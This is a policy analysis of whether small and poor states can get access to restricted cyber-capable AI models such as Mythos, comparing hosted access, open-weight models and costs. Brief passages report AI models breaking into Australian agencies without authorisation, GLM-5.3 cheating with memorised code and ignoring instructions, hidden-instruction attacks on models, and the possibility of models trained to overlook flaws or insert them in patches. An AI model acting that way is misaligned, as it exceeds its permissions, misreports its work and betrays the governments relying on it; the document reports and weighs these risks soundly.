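There are good reasons to expect more attacks on rich states. Criminals want victims who can pay, and an American hospital or a German manufacturer can usually pay more than a ministry in Malawi. Spies want military plans, advanced technology and diplomatic secrets, and large states have more of them. Rich countries also have more computers, so an attacker who tries every system reachable from the internet will find most victims there, even if each system is better protected.

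Small states have things that spies want, such as a vote at the United Nations, a port or a mining contract. A foreign intelligence service that wants to learn a small country's negotiating position has no reason to attack anyone else. In such attacks, the country's wealth matters less than its connection to a particular dispute, and the victim may never discover the attack.

Restricted AI models may also matter less than basic security. Google's analysts wrote that the methods of intrusion "remain the same", but that attackers now exploit stolen passwords and unpatched systems much faster. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker took full control of some networks through flaws from 2021 that the victims had not patched. A firewall stopped at least one attempt. IMF specialists Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*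 that their main concern is that attackers might exploit flaws faster, more often and more widely. They worry less about entirely new techniques.

This counts against the claim that access to the best models determines who gets attacked. But it does not make poorer agencies safer, because they are the most likely to have old flaws on their networks.

### Costa Rica in 2022

The harm an attack can do to a small state is easier to document. In April 2022, the criminal group Conti broke into the finance ministry of Costa Rica, then an upper-middle-income country of about 5 million people. Conti stole data, locked files and demanded $10 million, which it later raised to $20 million. The government refused to pay.

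The ministry shut down the platforms for filing taxes and clearing customs until June, and traders had to go back to paper forms. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president, and later said the attack had reached 27 public institutions. On 31 May, ransomware from another group, Hive, hit the agency that runs the public hospitals. The agency shut down its digital health records, and many patients missed appointments.

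Costa Rica suffered so much partly because it depended on a few systems. One ministry handled both taxes and customs, so a single break-in disrupted public finances and foreign trade at once. A small state also has few specialists, and if they are all rebuilding the tax system, nobody may be left to check the hospitals' systems. The United States, Spain and Microsoft were among those that helped, and in 2023 the US government promised $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's cyber defences.

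Rich countries suffer severe attacks too. In 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments, and disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country for weeks. The total damage was probably far greater than in Costa Rica, but the US government kept collecting taxes and clearing imports. Costa Rica's losses were larger relative to its size, and the attack there did more to impair the state's ability to function.

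This happened four years before Mythos Preview, and the attackers did not need an unknown flaw. The security firm AdvIntel concluded that Conti got in with stolen login details. The case is therefore evidence that a small state can be badly hurt, but not that AI has increased the danger. Costa Rica's case also became famous because it was so severe, and other small states have presumably dealt with attacks that few people remember. AdvIntel thought Conti mainly wanted publicity, which would make Costa Rica an exception to the rule that criminals choose targets for profit.

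### Whether attackers rehearse on poorer countries

A more specific claim is that attackers practise on poorer countries before they attack rich ones. The security company Performanta argued in 2024, as the Financial Times reported, that ransomware gangs tried out new programs on businesses in Africa, Asia and South America, where security was weaker, and then moved to richer targets in North America and Europe. One of its examples was Medusa, a ransomware group that attacked organisations in South Africa, Senegal and Tonga in 2023 and also claimed many victims in the United States and Europe.

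This could be true of some gangs. But Performanta sells security services, and the order of a group's victims doesn't reveal its intentions. A new gang with little skill would naturally begin with easy targets, whether or not it planned to move on. Many gangs have also started in rich countries. To show that a gang was rehearsing, a researcher would need evidence, such as messages between members, that the same people used early attacks to improve a tool they already meant to use elsewhere.

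Journalists and security experts have made a similar claim about Ukraine, calling it a test laboratory for Russian hackers. Russian state hackers cut off electricity there in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 they released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread to companies around the world. But the Russian government had other reasons to attack Ukraine. Its hackers surely learned from the attacks, but that does not mean that practice was the purpose. Ukraine is also a large country, so its experience is weak evidence about small ones.

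One detail in the PaperCut record resembles a rehearsal. Before breaking into the Australian victim, the attacker tested the exploits on patched and unpatched servers in Africa. GreyNoise includes the tests in its timeline but does not call them a rehearsal or say who owned the servers. Comparing patched and unpatched servers is a normal way to check an exploit, and the attacker may have picked the first suitable ones in a search result. Several African countries later appeared on the list of places to avoid, which would be odd if the attacker saw the continent as a training ground. The tests also came less than three hours before the Australian break-in, far too short a time for an African government to suffer a wave of attacks before anyone else.

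Rehearsal could become more or less common. A poorly monitored network is a safe place to practise, because nobody is likely to notice the attack and warn other potential victims. But an attacker who practises there learns little about getting past attentive defenders. AI also makes practice on real victims less necessary. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker had a private laboratory with a vulnerable copy of the software less than two hours after starting work, and could test there without alerting anyone.

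## Should access to restricted models be extended to more governments, and on what terms?

Wider access to Mythos would help most with software that no vendor will check on a government's behalf, such as a tax or customs system built by a local contractor. More governments should be able to have one of the strongest models search that software, as long as somebody can fix the flaws it finds, but this doesn't require giving every national CSIRT its own account. Wider access would do little about attacks like the PaperCut campaign, where the victims only needed to install a patch.

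### Complaints from those left out

Ten days after Project Glasswing launched, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". In an interview with Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, he called for a public agency to oversee such decisions, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. He also wanted governments to make developers responsible for avoiding harm to other countries' infrastructure.

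Bengio's objection is about who decides, so it supports wider access only indirectly. A public agency might admit fewer governments than Anthropic has. Anthropic also did not decide entirely alone. UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* reports that the company agreed not to release Mythos more broadly after requests from the White House. This would do little to reassure governments such as Kenya's or Peru's, which have no say over Anthropic or the White House.

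The best-known complaints came from rich countries, and access followed several of them. The Bank of England pressed Anthropic to include British banks and announced in April that they would start getting the model the following week. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*. Alastair MacGibbon, a former head of cybersecurity for the Australian government, said his country was "dangerously exposed" without Mythos, according to ASPI's *Anthropic unveils autonomous cyber-vulnerability discovery tool* (2026). In June, the Australian government was reportedly among the new users, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos AI access to Australia and 14 other countries*, a news digest.

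Poorer countries have had less success getting access. The first round left out most governments and central banks, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, a summary of Rina Chandran's May 2026 report for Rest of World, *Anthropic's Mythos and the global cybersecurity gap*. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, even the public version of Claude was unavailable until September 2026. The Congolese government said the change followed official outreach to Anthropic, but neither side explained what they had agreed, according to Mbaya's *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (2026).

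Developments Today also gives rich countries a selfish reason to help. Banks, suppliers and public agencies in different countries share networks, so a break-in at a weak one can spread to the others. This is a good argument for repairing weak systems abroad, but it doesn't require giving more governments access to the models, because somebody else could search for the flaws.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) considers how middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI developer, could improve their position. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Chatham House prefers that they coordinate with each other, because alignment would not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Countries that negotiate as a bloc can appeal to AI companies' interest in keeping customers'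 trust and avoiding widespread disruption.

In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy, Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha proposes a coalition of developing countries that would bargain together and share early warnings. The EU already negotiates as a bloc, yet its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months for access to Mythos, and smaller and poorer states would have less to offer. Sharing warnings may be easier than bargaining, since members could start without Anthropic's agreement.

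### Leaks, misuse and findings that nobody uses

Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, opposes tight restrictions but gives a fair account of the argument for them in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026). The most capable states can already carry out sophisticated attacks, but a strong model would let many more people do so. Restricting it could slow those people down and raise their costs, even if it did not stop the most determined.

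Every new user adds some risk of a leak. A government that uses Mythos over the internet does not receive the model's weights, so it cannot leak them. But an outsider could take over its account or steal its list of flaws, and an employee could misuse its access. Anthropic can close an account once it notices the problem, but that would not recover a stolen list. The NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit despite its money and expertise, so a small CSIRT can hardly promise better security.

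How much the risk grows depends more on the quality of the new users than on their number. If each of n users has a chance p of a leak in a given year, and leaks are independent, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 200 organisations have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 per cent. Adding 50 governments that are equally careful raises it to 22 per cent, but adding 50 that each have a 1 per cent chance of a leak raises it to about 50 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and leaks vary greatly in the damage they do, but the comparison suggests that strict security requirements would reduce the risk more than a low limit on the number of governments.

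A government may also misuse the model on purpose, against a rival or its own citizens. The closest precedent is Pegasus, a program for breaking into phones. Its Israeli maker, NSO Group, said it sold Pegasus only to vetted government agencies for use against criminals and terrorists. But researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found traces of its use against journalists and human rights lawyers in Mexico, so vetting by a private company was a weak safeguard there.

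Anthropic has more control over Mythos because the model runs on its own or its cloud partners' servers. The company can look for signs of an attack and limit what each customer may do. Scan-only access, like that in Claude Security, would limit misuse further, but it is difficult to verify that a state owns the code it submits. A security service could submit the code of a messaging app that dissidents use and claim that a ministry owned it.

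For poor countries, the strongest objection is that they lack the staff to make use of access. A CSIRT that cannot keep up with published patches gains little from a list of several hundred more flaws, and has to keep that list secret. An expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations points out that power and water systems are especially hard to fix because an update can stop them working with other equipment or cause wider failures. Even well-funded institutions may not be ready. Experts cited by the American Action Forum say central banks and financial regulators are well behind the banks they supervise in using AI.

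Anyone offering access could also provide engineers to check the findings and write the fixes. This would cost more, so a fixed budget would reach fewer countries, but helping five governments repair their tax systems would do more good than sending fifty governments reports they cannot use.

Baloo counters that restricting access hurts defenders more than attackers, because defenders are short of time, people and tools. She compares it to 1990s US export controls on strong encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders. Those controls failed largely because people could easily copy encryption software. People cannot copy Mythos without first stealing its weights, so controls on it should last longer. They are still unlikely to be permanent, because Anthropic itself expected rivals to catch up within a year.

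### Who should qualify

Anthropic has favoured organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. This protects the most people per account but rules out every ministry in a small country. A better test for governments would be whether the applicant runs important software that nobody else will check for flaws, and whether it can fix that software.

Those who decide which governments get access also have to decide which agencies within them can use the model. They could require an agency to be separate from the police and intelligence services, but this would exclude Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It may be more practical to restrict what agencies can do with the model. A defence team could scan code it had shown to be its own, but would need separate approval for any work that involved attacking a live system.

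Some decisions would be political whatever the rules. If two groups claimed to be the government of the same country, giving either of them Mythos would mean taking sides. A democracy that qualified one year might start jailing its opposition the next. A private company has little authority to make such judgements, which is the best reason for Bengio's public agency. But foreign governments could suspect an agency under US control of using access as a reward. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that measures against AI risk can also serve as political leverage.

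Woodward and Rogoyski more modestly propose that governments hosting leading developers publish their criteria for restricting models and keep access open for national cyber agencies and emergency responders in allied states, even when others lose it. This would have helped Britain or Japan in June 2026. It would do less for a non-aligned country such as Bhutan, unless it also covered defenders in states that are not formal allies.

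### Chokepoints and the example of GPS

Access can also make a state dependent on whoever provides it. Woodward and Rogoyski explain this with a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Many global networks run through a few central points, and a state that controls one of them can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

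One example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, US officials obtained SWIFT records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

With Mythos, the central points are Anthropic and the servers that run the model. The Commerce Department's licence requirement in June 2026 was an example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is also possible, because a government that submits its code for scanning shows the developer where its systems are weak. There is no public evidence that US officials have used Mythos to learn about a foreign government's flaws, but they could do so if they obtained Anthropic's records. Anthropic also needs some monitoring to catch misuse, so a developer cannot easily reduce the risk of spying without increasing the risk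 of misuse.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite GPS as a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, a close ally, built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of continued access is never fully credible when one state controls the service. They think such promises are even less credible for AI, because the private companies providing it also owe duties to their shareholders and must obey their home government.

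The comparison with GPS is imperfect because a GPS receiver only picks up signals, so the US government learns nothing when someone uses one, while a model's user has to send it something to work on. Galileo also didn't begin offering services until 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and a country that wants protection from next year's attacks cannot wait for a comparable project. Having several systems has still proved useful, because many phones now combine their signals and losing one matters less.

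Dependence also varies with how a government uses the model. If Mythos finds a flaw in a customs system and engineers fix it, the fix remains after access ends. But a government that relies on the model every day to watch its networks could suddenly lose much of its defence if access ended. A temporary search is therefore less risky for a poor state than a permanent service, though the state will need another search when its software changes.

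### Ways of providing access

The table lists several ways governments could benefit from a restricted model. The guarantee in the last row supplements the others, since it is useful only to a government that already has access.

| Arrangement | Who selects the users | Who can see the findings | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account for the national CSIRT | The developer, with some influence from its home government | The CSIRT, and potentially the developer | Model fees and skilled staff | The CSIRT finds more than it can repair, or someone steals its account |
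| A scan by the developer | The developer, or a donor that pays | The developer and the state | Model fees, human checking and repair | The developer delivers a report that nobody acts on |
| A scan by an allied agency | The ally's government | The ally, the state, and potentially the developer | The ally may pay but expect something in return | The ally keeps a flaw for spying, or relations break down |
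| Access through a regional body | The developer admits the body, whose members set priorities | The body's staff, the state concerned, and potentially the developer | A shared team and secure platform | States wait in a long queue, or one leak exposes several of them |
| A guarantee against withdrawal | Whoever negotiates the contract or treaty | No change | Legal work and possibly a higher price or political concessions | A government order overrides the promise |

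An account gives a CSIRT the most freedom, including to search for flaws in an emergency without asking anyone. It suits a country such as India, which has engineers and a lot of its own software. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of independent model testing and trained staff at tens of millions of dollars a year. Their rough estimate covers a broader programme than flaw-finding, but few small states could pay even a tenth of it.

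A scan by the developer needs fewer local specialists, because the developer's staff can run the search and remove the false alarms. Anthropic has committed $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing partners, according to iAfrica, so it could subsidise such work. The state would still need people who understood its software well enough to change it. The developer would also hold lists of unrepaired flaws in many countries' software, which would make it a valuable target for spies.

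US Cyber Command already sends teams to partner countries, at their invitation, mainly to look for intruders on their networks. An ally could extend such visits to search for unknown flaws in a small state's government software. The agreement for these visits should forbid the ally from using the findings for its own operations, since flaws covered by such agreements can bypass the full US disclosure process. The small state would have no reliable way to check whether the ally complied.

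A regional body lets several countries share specialists whom none could afford alone. If a team and its platform cost $10 million a year, ten members splitting the bill equally would pay $1 million each. That is good value for a medium-sized country, but it could be the whole cybersecurity budget of a very small one, so richer members or donors would have to cover the difference. Members may also distrust each other, since a country's most likely adversary is often its neighbour. The body could reduce this problem by sharing the details of each member's software flaws only with that member.

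Briefings are easier to provide than access. Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. A briefing can explain which kinds of flaw the model finds and how urgently banks should prepare, without giving anyone the means to attack. However, it cannot reveal the flaws in a particular country's payment system, and most small states are not members of the board.

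Guarantees matter most for governments that use a model continuously. *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that India had only just gained access through Glasswing when Washington's order took effect in June, and that users had no contractual remedy. A contract can require notice before a developer retires a model or raises its price, and it can let the customer finish a scan and keep the results. But no contract lets an American company ignore a lawful order from its own government, and courts commonly excuse a company from delivering when the law forbids it.

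A government that wants protection from such an order has to negotiate with the US government itself. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend agreements with published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American technology, and other governments may face similar terms. The US could break even a treaty in a crisis, but a treaty would make sudden withdrawal less likely and more damaging for Washington, which is probably the most that a small state can obtain.

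### A small state's tax system

Suppose a country of one million people has an online tax system that a local contractor wrote. The tax agency wants to use Mythos to find flaws in the system but does not want any foreign company or government to learn about them. The agency has the source code and two engineers who can change it, and the national cybersecurity budget is $1 million a year. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the model's price.

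The country could afford the search itself. Two million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, are 20 million tokens. At the Glasswing price of $25 per million tokens, the model could read them once for $500. A serious search would read each part many times. If it took 200 readings in total, they would cost $100,000. If the model also wrote 200 million tokens of notes and reports, at $125 per million, that would add $25,000. The total of $125,000 is an eighth of the country's annual cybersecurity budget.

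Repair takes much longer than the search. If the search finds 300 real flaws, and each takes half a day to confirm and three days to fix and test, the total is 1,050 working days. The two engineers would need about two years, and a leak of the list during that time would be dangerous.

The agency cannot fully meet its secrecy condition while the model runs on a foreign company's servers, because the model has to read the code to find the flaws. A promise not to look at the code or keep copies is useful, but the agency cannot verify it. Even a well-meaning developer can lose control of its systems. *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own models broke into four Australian agencies in 2026. OpenAI later apologised for the unauthorised access and for telling Australia late, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing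 as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). A country of one million people might have found it harder to get an apology, or the technical help that came with it.

The agency can still limit what it reveals. Its engineers should first remove real taxpayers' records, passwords and server addresses, which the model does not need. They could also divide the code into ten parts and submit each through a separate account, so that anyone who saw one part would not see the whole design. But this would also hide flaws that arise where parts interact, and ten parts form 45 pairs that could interact. The login and payment systems would probably have to be submitted together.

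The agency would be better protected if it searched only as much code at a time as the engineers can repair, because a flaw is of little use to a spy once it is fixed. If it works in ten batches of about 30 flaws each, a leaked list would contain at most about 30 unrepaired flaws instead of 300. Each batch would take the engineers roughly ten weeks, however, so a dangerous flaw in the last batch could stay hidden for nearly two years. The agency should therefore start with the parts that anyone on the internet can reach, such as the login page and document upload forms.

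Sending code in small batches doesn't protect what the agency has already sent. Anyone who kept a copy could search it again with a better model and find flaws that Mythos had missed. Keeping the source code at home is not complete protection either, since Mythos can analyse finished programs without it, according to ASPI. An attacker who stole a finished program from a government server could do the same with a comparable model.

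An allied agency could run the search instead, but that would only change which foreigners might learn of the flaws. A regional body would have the same problem, and neighbouring countries might learn of them too. A search inside the country, with a model that its own staff controlled, would come closest to what the agency wants, though the model would probably be weaker than Mythos.

The choice depends on whom the agency fears most. Criminals who could shut down tax collection for weeks, as Conti did in Costa Rica, are probably a greater danger to most small states than American spies, who may be able to get into the system anyway. Those states should accept the hosted search, but send their code in small batches and leave out taxpayers' data. A state in a serious dispute with Washington should keep its code at home and accept a weaker search.

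## Can a country rely on open or home-built models instead?

A country can download an open-weight model and use it to search its own code for flaws without permission from Anthropic or the US government. In 2026 the best of these models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, close enough to find real flaws in a tax or customs system. However, attackers can download them the same day, and running one securely takes hardware and staff that many small states lack. Very few countries could train a comparable model themselves.

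### How far behind open-weight models are

The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies. In July, the British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot AI released it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into exploits. The leading US models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not reach the top tier, full code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

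Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times in ten. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, had also averaged about 17 steps.

The testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A government without special access gets the public versions, which refuse many hacking requests, while Kimi K3 made no refusals that stopped the tests. For that government, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the gap in these scores.

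Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had given that model, which another Chinese company released in June, a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench. The joint assessment gave it 24, so differences of a few points between separate rounds of testing mean little.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses scores like these to estimate the lag in months, by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. The gap for models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.

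This method shows only when closed models passed a given level. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will make a similar jump.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 had developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If that is right, open models nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in under five months.

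Other tests show a wider gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, combines several tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells competing models and has argued that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread.

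| Open-weight model | Who estimated the lag | Estimated lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several cyber tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, several cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

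Closed models have also kept improving. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with the same ability would arrive between January and April 2027.

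### Who gains from a short lag

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. An excluded government gets none of this time for its own software. When the open weights come out, it gets them at the same time as attackers, who usually move faster. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign took four hours to go from a public advisory to a first victim, while an agency has to find suitable machines, run the search, confirm the results and write the fixes.

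Four months also gives everyone else little time to patch. The Glasswing firms fixed only 28 per cent of outsiders' reports within 90 days. If a vendor finds a flaw with Mythos on the first day and takes three months to release a patch, its customers have a month to install it before an open model can find the same flaw.

Whether an excluded country benefits from a longer lag between closed and open models depends on who its attackers are. A small state that mainly fears ransomware is better off with a long lag, because criminals who rely on open models would also have to wait while vendors fixed flaws and ministries installed the patches. A state in a dispute with a major power may be better off with a short lag, because a hostile intelligence service may already have an equally good closed model. A longer lag would then only extend the period in which that service can find flaws in the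 state's software and the state's own engineers cannot.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was "months" away from changing cyber threats. That estimate looks about right, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August and the PaperCut campaign, run with a publicly available DeepSeek model, began the same week. The warning was more useful to a ministry that could speed up its patching than to one without the staff to do so.

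### What a government needs to run one

Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, which are specialised AI chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $2.6 million, more than two and a half times the annual cybersecurity budget of the small state with the tax system. Renting 64 chips at an assumed $4 an hour each would cost about $43,000 a week. A flaw search is temporary, so renting makes more sense, provided the machines are in a data centre the government trusts.

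Smaller models and compression reduce costs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers in a version that stores each parameter in half the usual space. To check that compression had not made the model significantly worse, CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores.

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of scanning a government system with an open-weight model, but AISI's attack tests give a rough idea of the computing cost. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Searching the small state's tax system would use about 4.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $1,900 at GLM-5.2's rate, compared with $125,000 at the Glasswing price.

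The real saving would probably be smaller. Attack runs reread a lot of the same text, which providers usually bill at a discount, and a code search may reread less. The $46 is also based on Z.ai's advertised price for its hosted service. An agency that uses that service sends its code to a company in China, which may be worse than sending it to Anthropic. Keeping the code secret accounts for most of the cost, because the agency must own machines or rent ones it controls.

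The agency also takes over work that a closed model's developer would normally do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing as part of that work. This work needs people who understand both the model and the network, and a national CSIRT with five staff may have nobody to spare.

### How well open models find flaws

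Most of these tests measure attack skill, which is only indirect evidence of how well a model would search a ministry's code. There are some signs that open models are good at finding flaws too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of government agencies, banks and other organisations. CyberScoop reports that XBOW, another security company, found that cheaper models such as GLM-5.2 do well on many hacking tasks. Both companies employ specialists who know how to get good results from a model.

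Hacktron, a security firm, tested how many flaws different models could find in real code, including missing permission checks of the kind a tax system might have. With Hacktron's own software directing the search, GPT-5.5 found 89 per cent of the flaws, DeepSeek V4 69 per cent and GLM-5.2 60 per cent. GPT-5.5 found only 49 per cent when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. The evidence is weak because Hacktron was testing its own product, but it suggests that good search software can matter as much as the model.

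A weaker search may do the tax agency little harm at first, because its two engineers can fix only a limited number of flaws. If an open model found 180 flaws instead of Mythos's 300, confirming and fixing them would still take 630 working days. But an attacker with a better model could find the 120 flaws that the open model missed.

Tests on public code may also overstate the models' ability. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised during training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what has changed, but it can't make that comparison for a customs system that was not in its training data, which is the kind of software that a small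 state most needs to search. Irregular found the same behaviour in closed models, so they may also do worse on private code.

Mosk's study is a reason for caution about home-built models. Chinese firms could use models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others throughout the period, yet their disclosures rose far less than those of the Glasswing firms. This suggests that having domestic models a few months behind the best does not produce the same surge in repairs. But Mosk could not see how much the Chinese firms used the models to search for flaws, and his data cover only companies.

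### Trusting a foreign developer's model

A government can stop a downloaded model from sending anything abroad by running it on isolated machines. But a developer, or another government with influence over one, could in principle train a model to overlook certain flaws or to write patches that contain new ones, and the government using the model could not easily detect this. CAISI did not test for it in its assessment of GLM-5.2. An agency can reduce the risk by checking the code with a second model from a different country and having an engineer read every patch.

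Models can also disobey instructions even if their developers had no hostile intent. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. A model that ignores its limits while searching for flaws might attack a live system when it should only have read the code.

Attackers can also try to take control of the model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. CAISI found that no publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to the model were more successful, though it resisted them better than other open models did and less well than the US models did.

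Open-weight models also carry political risks. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a government has already downloaded, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could stop its companies from releasing future models, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July 2026, there were also reports that the United States was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and have machines ready to run them, instead of relying on a website or hosted service that could close.

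China is presenting itself as the more generous supplier. On 17 July, Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). This could appeal to a government with no invitation from Anthropic, but if that government came to rely on Chinese engineers and updates, it would be replacing one dependence with another.

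### Free tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A model needs software around it to choose what to search, test each suspected flaw and check the patch. Some of the best free software of this kind comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, required teams to build systems that could, without human help, find flaws in real open-source projects, prove that they were real and patch them.

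DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems as open source, and four did so when it announced the results.

At $152 a task, even a small national CSIRT could afford to use such a system. The figure doesn't include the salaries of the people who set it up, and adapting it to a country's own software would take a lot of work. The competition covered C and Java programs that already came with ways to test them automatically. The systems are best at finding flaws that make a program crash. A missing permission check in an online tax system wouldn't cause a crash, but it could be worse because it could let one taxpayer read another's file.

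The published systems also don't make a country independent, since most relied on commercial models from US companies. Engineers could connect an open-weight model instead, but would have to test whether the system still worked well. The 2025 results are a reasonable minimum for what a published system could do with an open-weight model, because the best open models have improved so much since then.

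### Running, adapting and training models

Woodward and Rogoyski think a state with little existing capacity could achieve some kinds of control over "sovereign" AI but could not train frontier models. The table gives their rough cost estimates.

| Kind of control | What the state does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Operates its own machines for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
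| Governing data | Controls the data that models use, with legal power to audit them | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| Adapting models | Trains an open-weight model further for national languages or priority subjects | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Checks what models can do and employs people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training at the frontier | Builds a model that competes with the best | Over $1 billion for a single training run by 2027 |

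The first row describes machines for a whole government. A state that only wants to search its own code for flaws could spend far less, as the rental example shows.

Adapting an existing model may be the most underrated option. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. So further training can add a lot of cyber skill to a model that anyone can download. But Z.ai has experienced researchers and its own large training operation. Also, Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of under $10 million is for adapting a model to languages and specialised subjects, which may be easier to teach than cyber skills.

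Their case against frontier training rests mainly on rising costs. Since 2020, the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year. If a state spent $500 million on a run this year, keeping pace would cost about $1.75 billion next year and $6 billion the year after. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The researchers needed are scarce and expensive, and much of what they know comes from having trained earlier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models.

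Rich countries also struggle to build their own models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a leading training cluster needs. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 but still depends on American chips.

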